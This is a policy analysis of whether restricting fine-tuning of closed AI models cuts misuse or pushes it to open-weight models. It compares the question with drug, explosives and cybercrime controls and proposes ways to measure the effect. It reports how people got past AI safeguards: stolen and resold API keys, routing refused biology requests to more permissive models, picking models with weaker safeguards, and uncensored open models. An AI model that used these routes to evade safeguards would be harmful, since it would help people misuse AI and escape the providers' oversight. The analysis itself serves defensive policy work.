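Some of these users used different models for different tasks. A China-based defence researcher used Claude to write software for attacking air defences, and connected that software to a model running on an internal network. An app studio that ran a deceptive network of dating apps used Claude to hold conversations with at least 25,000 people. The studio also used a small model from another developer to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to edit profile pictures.

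A case from Mali shows how this division of labour can weaken a ban. A consultant needed Claude's help to design a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, which were good enough for the task and which no outside company controlled. When Anthropic closed the consultant's account, it stopped further design work but could not affect the system already in use.

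*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group, reports that tools sold as independent criminal models can depend on closed ones. The sellers of Xanthorox, an underground toolkit, advertised it as a custom, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages, but Google found that it ran on several commercial and third-party products, including the company's own Gemini. Google disabled the accounts it had identified. It concluded from this case and from English- and Russian-language forums that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones.

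Google could identify what powered Xanthorox because some of the requests went to Gemini. It would have much more trouble confirming that a rival toolkit ran on a private open-weight model, so its finding applies to some underground products but not necessarily to most. Still, anyone counting advertisements for "custom" criminal AI would overestimate how many people had left the closed providers.

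### Stolen and resold access

Customers who use a closed model through an API identify themselves with a key, a secret code that the provider uses to bill them. Anyone who steals the key can use the model in the customer's name. Anthropic lists three advantages for the thief: the thief can resell the key, the victim pays for the computing, and the activity appears to come from the victim. Thieves also take session tokens, which keep a user logged in to an account.

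Several operations in Anthropic's report depended on such theft:

- One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and related organisations for a month using only stolen keys. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.
- People linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.
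- A Russian-speaking criminal broke into an AI company's testing system and took its keys for several providers, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

Anthropic says these keys came from its customers' systems, not its own. Some criminal groups now steal AI access as their main business and sell it through brokers, who supply unauthorised resellers. Google also reports a thriving black market in AI keys.

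Buyers in this market can also be cheated. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold supposedly discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' own Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Downloading an open-weight model from a reputable site carries less of this risk, though downloaded software can also be malicious.

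A stolen or resold account for a closed model gets around identity checks, regional blocks and bans, and can be free to use, but the model still refuses many requests. An uncensored open-weight model refuses very little, and nobody monitors it on a private machine, but the user has to supply the computing power and may get worse results. Someone who has been banned might therefore buy a new account, while someone whose requests keep being refused has more reason to switch to an open-weight model.

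Accounts meant for trusted users attract criminals because they can solve both problems. Some providers give approved security teams access with fewer restrictions. The security company ReliaQuest found a forum seller offering such accounts for $140, a price that later rose to $600, and ordinary API keys at 80 per cent off. One forum user claimed to have already paid someone $500 for an account. ReliaQuest says in *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* that it could not fully verify these offers. Some may be scams, but buyers were clearly interested.

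Criminals could also try to steal or rent the accounts of approved fine-tuning customers, such as those Microsoft lets train GPT-5. Three weeks with a stolen key, as in the ShinyHunters case, would usually be enough to train and use a model. None of these threat reports describes anyone fine-tuning a closed model through stolen access. But Anthropic was unlikely to see this, because its ordinary customers could fine-tune only Claude 3 Haiku, and only through Amazon.

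Diversion to stolen accounts also harms the account owners. A business whose key is stolen may face a large bill, and the provider may suspend its account for the thief's actions. If tighter restrictions increase demand for stolen accounts, estimates of net risk reduction should include this harm along with any misuse that moves to open models.

### What people do after a refusal or a ban

Anthropic describes several cases in which a safeguard or a ban changed what someone did next. Some of these users were trying to copy Claude's abilities into their own models, but their reactions are still evidence of how people respond to restrictions.

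| User | Obstacle | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of a platform for life-science researchers | Refusals and a ban in May 2026 | Returned to Claude within days and sent biology requests to more permissive models |
| Bird flu researcher | Safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models | Worked with the older Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
| Alibaba | Ban on nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts | Moved its requests to a second pool of accounts |
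| Z.ai | Safeguards on Claude Fable | Turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival US company's best model |
| Kenyan political campaigner | Apparent enforcement by OpenAI | Anthropic found the operation on Claude after OpenAI warned it about repeat offenders |

The life-science platform is the closest documented case to a move from a banned closed model to open weights. It served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Some were virologists, and one grant application proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The research could help with vaccines as well as weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that anyone meant harm.

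Before the ban, the operator had built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. After the ban, the operator returned with new identities and extended the system. Before each update, a test checked that sensitive biology requests would not reach Claude. Anthropic does not say whether any of the "more permissive" models had open weights. The refusals moved particular requests to other models, but the operator kept using Claude for other work, and the ban kept the operator away for only a few days.

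In the bird flu case, Anthropic's restrictions seem to have reduced the help a user received. The researcher was planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Because the stronger Claude models blocked this work, the researcher used two models from 2025, exchanging thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Anthropic judged that they gave limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design, and much less than its more capable models would have given. Newer open-weight models were free at the time, so the researcher apparently preferred the easiest alternative to the strongest. But Anthropic might not know if the researcher was also using an open-weight model.

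The most explicit example of displacement involves Z.ai, whose employees were collecting answers from leading US models to improve the hacking ability of GLM-5.3. They gave up on Fable after its safeguards degraded their results and switched to two other closed models. Anthropic says they chose those models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. A provider's restrictions can therefore fail when a competitor's models or its own older ones have weaker safeguards, even if no open model is a good substitute.

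The Kenyan case is less certain. OpenAI had told Anthropic about people returning to its platform after earlier enforcement. Anthropic used the tip to find a campaigner who was using Claude to write political tweets that appeared spontaneous, in batches of 50. The campaigner may have moved to Claude after a ban or may have used both services all along.

The lack of a clear case of a banned user switching to an open-weight model is only weak evidence that such switches are rare, because neither the closed model's provider nor the open model's developer can see them. Investigators would usually find out only if the user made a mistake, such as leaving a server unsecured, and someone could link that server to the banned account.

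### What criminals say about their choice

Criminals use online forums to discuss which models they like, so these discussions might reveal people who left closed models. Two security companies reviewed such discussions in 2026 and reached partly different conclusions.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found growing interest among forum users in running open models privately to escape moderation and bans and keep their activity secret. But those who tried it often complained that the models made things up, and a seller of hacking tools called private models "more of a burden than something productive." Many users instead compared closed providers to find the least restrictive. Check Point concluded that closed models were still the practical choice even for openly malicious users.

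ReliaQuest found that forum users were still interested in closed models for high-quality work, but it saw a more lasting shift towards uncensored open models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. People who used these open models valued predictable answers, privacy and control, and accepted that the models were less capable. Forum users devoted whole threads to ranking them. ReliaQuest also argues that imperfect safeguards are still useful, because an attacker pushed onto a weaker or less reliable model will usually do worse work.

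Part of the disagreement may be due to timing. Check Point covered January and February 2026, whereas ReliaQuest quotes a user discussing Claude Opus 4.8, which was in use by mid-2026. Open-weight models improved considerably in the meantime. Some of the forum users Check Point studied were also testing poor substitutes, including uncensored models from 2023. They might have been less disappointed with the best open-weight models of early 2026, though those need much more expensive hardware.

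The companies also may have read different forums, and neither says how many people held each view. Forum posts are an unreliable guide to which models people use. Sellers exaggerate, beginners ask about software they never install, and Check Point acknowledges that capable attackers leave few traces on open forums. One such developer used a commercial coding tool from ByteDance to write VoidLink, a sophisticated hacking program with more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point learned this only because of a security mistake.

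Of these sources, only Check Point Research directly discusses whether criminals fine-tune models. It found that they talked about fine-tuning as something they hoped to do. Forum users estimated that a private model of the quality they wanted would cost between $5,000 and $50,000 and take 3 to 12 months to train. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that removing a model's refusals can cost very little, so these estimates reflect high ambitions or poor information.

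One competent person can train an uncensored model and publish it as a free download that thousands of people use. The number of criminals who fine-tune models is therefore a poor measure of how much crime depends on fine-tuning.

### Sexual images and deepfakes

People who make sexual images of children or of non-consenting adults mostly use open models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute, counted nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable image models that people had adapted to depict particular individuals. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96 per cent of the models depicted women, and many had descriptions suggesting that their makers intended sexual use. The count does not measure how many abusive images people made, and it excludes models shared privately.

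The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Better detection may account for some of the increase, but is unlikely to explain a rise this large. The charity's analysts said in 2025 that offenders appeared to be fine-tuning freely available models on existing abuse material. They see the videos more often than the software that made them, so they infer the method partly from offenders' discussions.

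Open models appeal more to people who make sexual images of children than to hackers. A modest image model can run on a home computer, and these offenders already have the pictures they need to adapt it. They also have strong reasons to keep their activity off a company's servers. Closed providers can refuse their requests more firmly, because offenders have no excuse comparable to a hacker's claim to be testing a network's security.

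A closed service that allows such images can still be misused on a large scale. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users used xAI's closed model Grok to undress or sexualise real people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Free models that could make similar images had existed for years, but many of the people who used Grok this way had probably never installed one, and a refusal would have stopped at least some of them.

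## What carries over from drug controls to AI models

Precursor controls worked when they removed an ingredient that producers depended on and could not quickly replace. Few restrictions on fine-tuning do that today, because open-weight models have overtaken the closed models that companies are known to let customers fine-tune. The drug studies still help to predict which restrictions will work better, but model weights differ from chemicals in ways that mostly make access harder to restrict.

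### Why precursor controls failed, applied to fine-tuning

The 2005 US rule on mixtures containing acetic anhydride had no visible effect because heroin makers were buying the pure chemical. Fine-tuning restrictions may have the same weakness. Most of the hackers whose tools investigators have identified used prompts to get past a closed model's refusals, so they didn't need to fine-tune one. If the comparison holds, cybercrime will hardly change when OpenAI stops accepting fine-tuning jobs in January 2027.

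The mixtures rule may still have closed off a fallback, and restrictions on fine-tuning could do the same. If providers make their models much harder to misuse by prompting, more people will want to train the refusals away, and restrictions that had stopped hardly anyone will begin to matter. While a model is still easy to misuse by prompting, its provider gains little from strict checks on training data.

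US limits on shop sales of cold remedies closed many small laboratories but barely affected the drug market, because they supplied only a small share of it. Restrictions that stop only beginners are more useful where beginners cause much of the harm. Australia may be such a case. Giommoni and colleagues found that treatment admissions changed there after similar rules, and suggest that small laboratories played a different role in that market. In AI, two of the hacking groups that CrowdStrike identified had only simple software and still broke into numerous organisations. AISI considers safeguards on open models useful against unsophisticated users, even though anyone with some skill can disable them.

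But a beginner can download a model that someone more skilled has already uncensored. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) counted about 7,000 uncensored models on Hugging Face.

Supply from elsewhere weakened many drug controls, though Mexican imports offset the US restrictions less in places far from the border. Distance doesn't limit access to open-weight models in this way, and most are free to download. Using them for misuse still takes hardware, money and skill. Restricting fine-tuning of closed models should therefore deter a teenager with an old laptop more than a criminal group with its own servers. It should deter hardly anyone if a careless hosting company will train and run an open model for a small fee.

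### Whether open-weight AI resembles methamphetamine or cocaine

There is only thin evidence that methamphetamine producers adapt more easily than cocaine producers, but the contrast is a useful way to sort kinds of AI misuse. Open-weight models mostly resemble the methamphetamine case, because many developers in several countries publish capable ones and a user who loses access to one can download another.

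Cyberattacks fit this pattern best, because any strong programming model helps with hacking. AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and the lag has been somewhat shorter since. An attacker who waits for an open model to catch up therefore waits about as long as the shortest methamphetamine shortages lasted. Long, complicated attacks are a partial exception, because open models still complete few of them.

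Biology is harder to classify because an attacker needs a laboratory as well as a model. The laboratory work resembles cocaine production, since it depends on equipment, materials and practical experience that nobody can download. The model seems easier to replace. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI ran before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The open model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

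The best models in that test all scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance, so the questions may have been too easy to separate them. Good answers also don't guarantee successful experiments. But if the scores are a fair guide, restricting closed models controls the part of the attack that is easiest to replace. Controls on materials and laboratory access would be more like the cocaine rules that seemed to work.

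Restrictions on fine-tuning closed models would matter more for biology if open developers filtered dangerous material out of their training data. Casper says such filtering makes a model about ten times as resistant to tampering. Even so, current methods withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights.

Open models can already make abusive images well enough that restricting closed models does not create a shortage for people willing to install an open one. Restrictions can still stop people who would only misuse a tool they already use. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of a sample of 20,000 images Grok made on X in late December 2025 showed people in minimal clothing. By mid-January, after xAI apparently added safeguards, the share was below 10 per cent. However, Grok's own app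 and website still produced much more explicit images, and some users may have moved there.

The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* also concludes that basic safeguards can reduce this abuse, and reports that a few accounts produced a substantial share of it. Banning those accounts might work like closing the companies that supplied methamphetamine makers, which had some of the largest effects in the drug studies. But opening a new account is much easier than replacing a chemical importer, so the effect probably wouldn't last as long.

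One study, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), has tried to measure displacement in this field directly. In spring 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a major site for such images, shut down. The study examined three other forums, using each forum's other pornographic sections to predict how much people would have posted in its deepfake and AI sections without these events.

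One forum's deepfake section had 737 more posts a week than predicted, and a request board on 4chan had 3,294 more. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity instead of suppressing it. Judging by their own figures, much of the increase probably had another cause. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 134 a week, so its former users could hardly account for 737 extra posts a week. Better image tools may have attracted new people during the same months, and that increase would not have shown up in the ordinary pornography sections. The rise on the forum with 737 extra posts also began in March, before either event. The study is good evidence that the law and the closure did not reduce activity on these forums, but it does not establish how many people moved.

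### How model weights differ from chemicals

Methamphetamine makers use up their chemicals and have to buy more, and police can seize their stock. Model weights can be reused indefinitely, and copying them costs almost nothing. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people. It deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had organised to save copies and put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", with a separate website to help people find them.

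Destroying nine tenths of a chemical stock would cause a severe shortage, but any number of people can use a single surviving copy of a model. Suppose a model is taken offline after 1,000 people have downloaded it, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of putting it back. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. Deleting the public copies still makes a model harder to find, which may be enough to stop a casual user.

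Nobody can reverse an open release, which weakens gating further. The US government restricted sodium permanganate years after it had come into use as a substitute, which may have disrupted the cocaine market. Governments could not do the same to an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded, and could only limit later and better models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to assess the range of modified versions that could follow a release, including versions deliberately trained to cause harm.

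Open and closed AI models both improve every few months, unlike the chemicals used to make heroin. Whether restrictions on closed models stay useful as open models improve depends on whether the crime also gets harder. Writing a convincing scam letter takes about as much skill as it did two years ago, so once an open model can do it, restricting closed models no longer helps. A well-defended network, however, gets harder to attack as its owners adopt better tools. As long as they keep doing so, restrictions that keep attackers a few months behind can remain useful.

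The harm from drugs is spread over a huge number of doses, so a control that removes a fifth of the supply probably prevents about a fifth of the harm. The worst AI misuse would be rare, and a few people would cause all of it. Suppose 100 people want to release a dangerous virus, but only two have the training to succeed. Stopping 90 of the other 98 would not reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but stopping one of the two would halve it. A count of refusals doesn't show whether the people refused could have succeeded.

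Zhang proposes describing potential attackers by six attributes, including their prior knowledge, their money and how far ahead they plan. How far ahead they plan determines how much a delay helps. A six-month drug shortage permanently prevents some overdoses, but a six-month delay to a planned attack helps only if the attackers give up, get caught or meet better defences. A group with a plan lasting several years may not mind the wait.

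Drug makers also risk discovery each time they restock. If a producer buys a controlled chemical every month and each purchase carries a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of discovery within two years is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent. Someone who uses an open-weight model needs to download it only once, and usually nobody checks. But people who rent computers to run a large model have to keep paying, so hosting companies are the nearest equivalent to chemical suppliers.

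Finally, nobody tracks AI misuse the way officials track drug prices and purity, so a partial success would be hard to recognise. Researchers could estimate from prices how far imports had weakened the US methamphetamine controls. A fine-tuning restriction that lost most of its effect to open models would still have prevented some harm, but without similar data, its supporters and critics could only guess how much.

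### Explosives, software exploits and attacks for hire

Controls on explosives may be a better comparison for rare, severe attacks, since a bomber may need to buy materials only once. Narrow controls have a poor record here too. When the authorities in Northern Ireland restricted individual chemicals, the Provisional IRA changed its tactics and caused as much damage as before, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). The report recommended controlling several chemicals together and listed 28 that bomb makers could use. It also warned that terrorists could turn to knives, guns or vehicles. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) mentions reports of criminals looking for supplies online or in countries with looser rules.

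Explosives controls can also help the police find the buyer, a benefit that the drug studies hardly measure. The National Academies cite preliminary evidence that European Union controls on shop sales of chemicals used in explosives reduced the amount on the market and helped the authorities investigate suspicious incidents, at some cost to industry and users. By analogy, a provider that refuses a fine-tuning job for a weapon should also report it, because the report could prevent an attack even if an equally good open model existed. But this works only if the attacker applies to a provider. Unlike a bomb maker, who usually has to get chemicals from someone, an attacker can download a model without dealing with anyone.

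Software exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, resemble model weights more than any chemical does, because people can copy them freely and nobody can recall them after publication. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* analysed flaws that became public between 2017 and 2020. When someone published exploit code before a fix existed, attacks began 98 days earlier on average, and organisations fixed the flaw about 10 days more slowly. Flaws with public exploit code also attracted nearly 15 times as much attack activity, though people may write exploits mainly for the flaws most worth attacking. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* gives another possible explanation, that publication helps security companies notice attacks that were already happening.

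If the comparison with exploits holds, the value of a restriction depends on how many repairs defenders finish before open models catch up. Cyentia found that organisations took about 22 days to fix flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and more than 900 days to fix the same share of flaws in Linux and SAP products. A six-month lag is more than enough for the Google and Microsoft flaws but far too short for many others.

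Police action against "booters" is a useful test of whether stopping beginners has a lasting effect. These websites let customers pay a few dollars to knock another site offline by flooding it with traffic. Most customers appear to be young and inexperienced, since few try to hide their location. Police seized about 60 web addresses in December 2022 and May 2023. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* reports that more than half of the sites seized in December came back, typically within a day, but visits to the revived sites fell by 80 to 90 per cent.

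Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent after the December seizures. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu and Kristoff, 2025) found that the effect lasted at most about six weeks and that the May seizures had almost none. Smaller services took over. Beginners can evidently find a substitute within weeks if it is as easy to use as the original. Training an open model is harder than switching to another booter, so restrictions on fine-tuning closed models could deter beginners for longer, unless hosting companies make open models as convenient as closed ones.

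Wealthy customers have also found new suppliers. The Carnegie Endowment found that governments moved from older spyware companies, such as FinFisher and Hacking Team, to alternatives such as NSO Group. Restricting fine-tuning of one provider's models is unlikely to stop a government that can hire engineers to fine-tune an open-weight model.

### When gating should prevent harm

The table combines the lessons from drugs, explosives and software. The first two rows matter most. If an easily obtained open model works equally well, or if people can get the same help by prompting the closed model, a strict fine-tuning gate prevents almost no harm. If neither is true, the factors in the other rows affect how much harm the gate prevents. The examples in the last row are judgements about late 2026, and a better open model could move any of them to the right.

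| Condition | Much harm prevented | Some harm prevented | Little or no harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, after training for the task | Cannot do it | Does it less reliably or at greater cost | Does it equally well |
| Other ways to get the closed model's help, such as prompting or a stolen account | Rarely work | Work with effort | Work easily |
| Strength of the gate | Stops most harmful jobs, including disguised ones | Stops crude attempts | Easy to get past |
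| People who cause most of the harm | Beginners acting on impulse | A mixture of beginners and experts | Skilled, patient or well-funded groups |
| What a refused person needs in order to switch | Scarce data, expensive hardware and expertise | Rented computers and some skill | A free, ready-made model |
| What defenders do with the delay | Repair the weakness for everyone | Protect some targets | Nothing, or too little before open models catch up |
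| Likely example | Refusing to let unvetted customers train the best closed models for complex network attacks | Stopping casual users from training a popular closed image service on photographs of real people | Screening GPT-4.1 training jobs for fraud |

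## How to measure the net reduction in risk

A provider knows how many harmful fine-tuning jobs it refused, but not how much harm the refusals prevented. The amount prevented depends on who the refused users were, how many of them switched to open-weight models, and what they managed to do afterwards. Researchers can estimate each of these separately and then combine the estimates.

### A formula for each group of users

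The calculation starts with the harm that people would have done through closed fine-tuning if nobody had stopped them. Each group of users needs its own figures, because a teenager trying out a scam and an experienced hacking team differ both in how readily they switch and in how much damage they do. For a group *g*, let *H* be the harm its members would have done with the closed model, *s* the share of that harm due to people who switch, and *r* the harm they do with the substitute relative to the original. Net risk reduction is then

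$$N = \sum_{g} H_g\,(1 - s_g r_g) - M$$

*M* is the extra harm that occurs because the provider can no longer monitor the people who leave. For example, if the provider would have closed a user's account halfway through a fraud, the user instead completes the fraud on a private machine. To avoid counting this harm twice, *r* should compare the two models over the same period of use, and *M* should cover only what happens after the provider would have stepped in.

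The numbers in this example are invented. Assume that everyone within a group does equal harm, so *s* is also the share of people who switch.

| Group | Harm without the restriction | Share who switch | Substitute's relative harm | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 casual fraudsters | $100,000 | 30% | 0.8 | $76,000 |
| 10 organised fraudsters | $200,000 | 90% | 1.0 | $20,000 |
| 10 skilled hackers | $300,000 | 100% | 1.1 | −$30,000 |

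The hackers do more harm than before because they move to an open-weight model that is better than the closed one they lost. Across all three groups, the restriction prevents $66,000 of harm. If lost monitoring costs $30,000, the net reduction is $36,000, or 6 per cent of the original $600,000. Because 57 of the 100 people gave up, a provider that counted people instead of harm would greatly overestimate the restriction's effect.

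The result can easily turn negative. If a hosting company makes open-weight training as simple as the closed service was, 90 per cent of the casual fraudsters might switch and do as much harm as before. The restriction would then prevent only $10,000 of their harm, the net reduction across the three groups would be zero, and the loss of monitoring would add $30,000 of harm. If no monitoring is lost, a group's harm rises only if *s* times *r* exceeds 1, which requires a substitute more harmful than the original.

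People who switch don't all choose the same substitute, so *s* times *r* has to be calculated for each substitute and added up. For example, suppose a restriction turns away ten fraudsters who would each have done equal harm. Four train an open-weight model that is 80 per cent as useful to them, two use stolen accounts and lose nothing, two use a search engine that is 40 per cent as useful, and two abandon the fraud. The sum is 0.32 + 0.20 + 0.08, or 0.6, so the restriction prevents 40 per cent of the harm. Leaving out the search engine would overstate the benefit, because people who stop using AI may still commit fraud.

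For rare disasters, *H* is a probability multiplied by a loss. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that costs $100 billion comes to $10 million a year, which would be far larger than any other row of the table. Nobody knows such a probability to within a factor of ten, so an evaluation should report catastrophic risks separately from everyday crime. Even listing the groups may take some work. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

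### Costs to legitimate users

The formula leaves out the costs to honest customers. An evaluation should report these costs next to the net reduction instead of subtracting them, because a single total would not show that the customers who pay are different people from the victims who benefit. In the example above, if 20 honest firms each spent $3,000 moving to another model, their total cost would be $60,000. That is more than the $36,000 of net benefit, but a tenth of the $600,000 that the provider might claim to have prevented.

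Blemings and Cunningham found that precursor controls continued to burden buyers of cold medicine after the benefits had shrunk. How long fine-tuning restrictions burden customers depends on the kind of restriction. When a provider closes its fine-tuning service, a firm does most of the extra work once, to retrain an open-weight model or rewrite its prompts. Screening slightly burdens customers with every job, through waiting time and mistaken refusals, for as long as it continues.

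Providers could measure delays from their own logs, and mistaken refusals by reviewing appeals. Only a survey would find the customers who quietly dropped a project or settled for a worse product. The survey should also include people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

Academic research probably loses little overall. Researchers seldom fine-tune closed models, and Miller and colleagues identified eight kinds of research use, five of which were possible only with open weights, including compressing a model and combining it with others. Research on the safety of fine-tuning services is an exception. Qi and colleagues and Egler and colleagues ran their experiments through OpenAI's API, and after January nobody outside the company will be able to repeat them on the same models.

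### The displacement quotient

The formula requires knowledge of individual choices that researchers seldom have. Criminologists have a cruder measure that needs only counts of incidents. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient to compare what happens in an area where police act with what happens nearby:

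$$\text{WDQ} = \frac{B_1/C_1 - B_0/C_0}{A_1/C_1 - A_0/C_0}$$

*A* is the number of crimes in the restricted area, *B* the number in the area to which crime may move, and *C* the number in a control area that the restriction should not affect. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the restriction. For fine-tuning, *A* could be misuse of a provider's fine-tuned models, *B* misuse of open-weight models, and *C* a kind of online crime committed without customised models.

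Suppose *A* falls from 100 to 60, *B* rises from 50 to 70 and *C* stays at 1,000. The numerator is 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02 and the denominator is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, so the quotient is −0.5, which means that the increase in *B* offset half of the reduction in *A*. A value below −1 would mean that more harm appeared in *B* than disappeared from *A*, and a positive value would mean that *B* improved as well.

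The choice of control can change the answer considerably. If *C* had risen from 1,000 to 1,200 because online crime was growing everywhere, *B* would have been expected to reach 60 even without displacement. The quotient would then be about −0.17, meaning that displacement offset only a sixth of the gain. AI misuse is growing quickly, so a study without a good control would mistake much of that growth for displacement.

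Bowers and Johnson attribute displacement to a restriction only if crime fell in the target area. A rise in open-weight misuse after a provider tightens its screening is therefore not displacement if as many harmful jobs get through as before. The quotient is also erratic when *A* barely changes. If *A* falls from 100 to 98 and *B* rises from 50 to 54, the quotient is −2, although both changes could easily be due to chance.

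Because the quotient is a ratio, it doesn't measure how many crimes a project prevented. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* also gives the total net effect, which adds up the difference between expected and actual crimes in both areas. In the first example, with *C* constant, it is (100 − 60) + (50 − 70), or 20 crimes prevented. In a project the Center works through, crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 around it, while the comparison area rose from 308 to 318. The total net effect was about 131 crimes prevented, roughly 27 of them in the surrounding area.

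Counts this small can change a lot by chance. If the incidents in the first example occur independently, the estimate of 20 prevented crimes has a margin of error of about 35, so the true effect could be zero. *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler, 2018) makes the same point about small areas, where a project with a baseline of 20 crimes has to prevent 15 of them to produce even weak evidence that it worked. Companies publish dozens of AI misuse cases a year, and very few involve fine-tuning, so published cases alone will not be enough to measure the net reduction in risk.

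Choosing *B* is harder for AI than for burglary. In *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, Cahill (2011) drew rings 1,000 and 2,000 feet around redeveloped housing sites in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C. Physical distance can't identify which models are the nearest alternatives to GPT-4.1. A study would need several versions of *B*, such as rival closed services, stolen accounts and open-weight training on rented computers, and it would still miss training on private machines. Cahill also stresses that the quotient is descriptive, so it can suggest that displacement occurred but cannot establish the cause.

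*Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, which uses a Minneapolis policing experiment as its example, argues that ordinary evaluations detect displacement poorly because their designers focus on the main effect. Providers' misuse reports have the same weakness because they cover only the provider's own service.

### Adding rebound

Both measures compare two moments, but a restriction's effect can fade. A simple way to include this is to convert the effect into months of harm averted. If a restriction cuts misuse by 50 per cent at first and the effect then fades evenly to nothing over 18 months, the average cut is 25 per cent, and

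$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times 18 = 4.5$$

The restriction prevents as much harm as 4.5 months of unrestricted misuse would have caused. Assuming that the initial reduction in misuse lasted for the whole period would wrongly double this figure to nine months.

Misuse may rise again suddenly when a new open-weight model is released, because everyone gets access to it on the same day. If restrictions halve the harm from misuse for five months and then stop having any effect, they prevent only as much harm as would otherwise have occurred in 2.5 months.

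Misuse can also end up higher than it would have been without the restrictions. People pushed towards open-weight models may become skilled at using them and keep using them, much as methamphetamine producers learned to work with other ingredients. If misuse settled 10 per cent above its expected level after the 18 months, the extra harm would cancel the 4.5-month gain in 45 months.

A study of fine-tuning restrictions should track both the price of illicit access and the harm to victims for at least 18 months, because the two may return to their earlier levels at different speeds. Drug prices and drug-related harm did so after the 1995 closure of a methamphetamine supplier.

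### How researchers test uplift

The ratio *r* depends on how much different models help the same people with the same task. The best way to measure this is to randomly assign people different tools and compare how many succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

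The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

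| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

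So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The planners had expected success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it does not rule out that the models gave some help.

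The trial cannot show how much current models help, or how much an experienced biologist would gain. It also did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and participants could not study at home. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Computer-based tests can give very different results from the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* found that novices with AI answered over 17 per cent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for those with only the internet. Written questions measure knowledge, whereas the laboratory trial also tested whether people could do the work. Evaluating fine-tuning restrictions with written tests alone would therefore probably exaggerate the harm that the restrictions prevent in biology.

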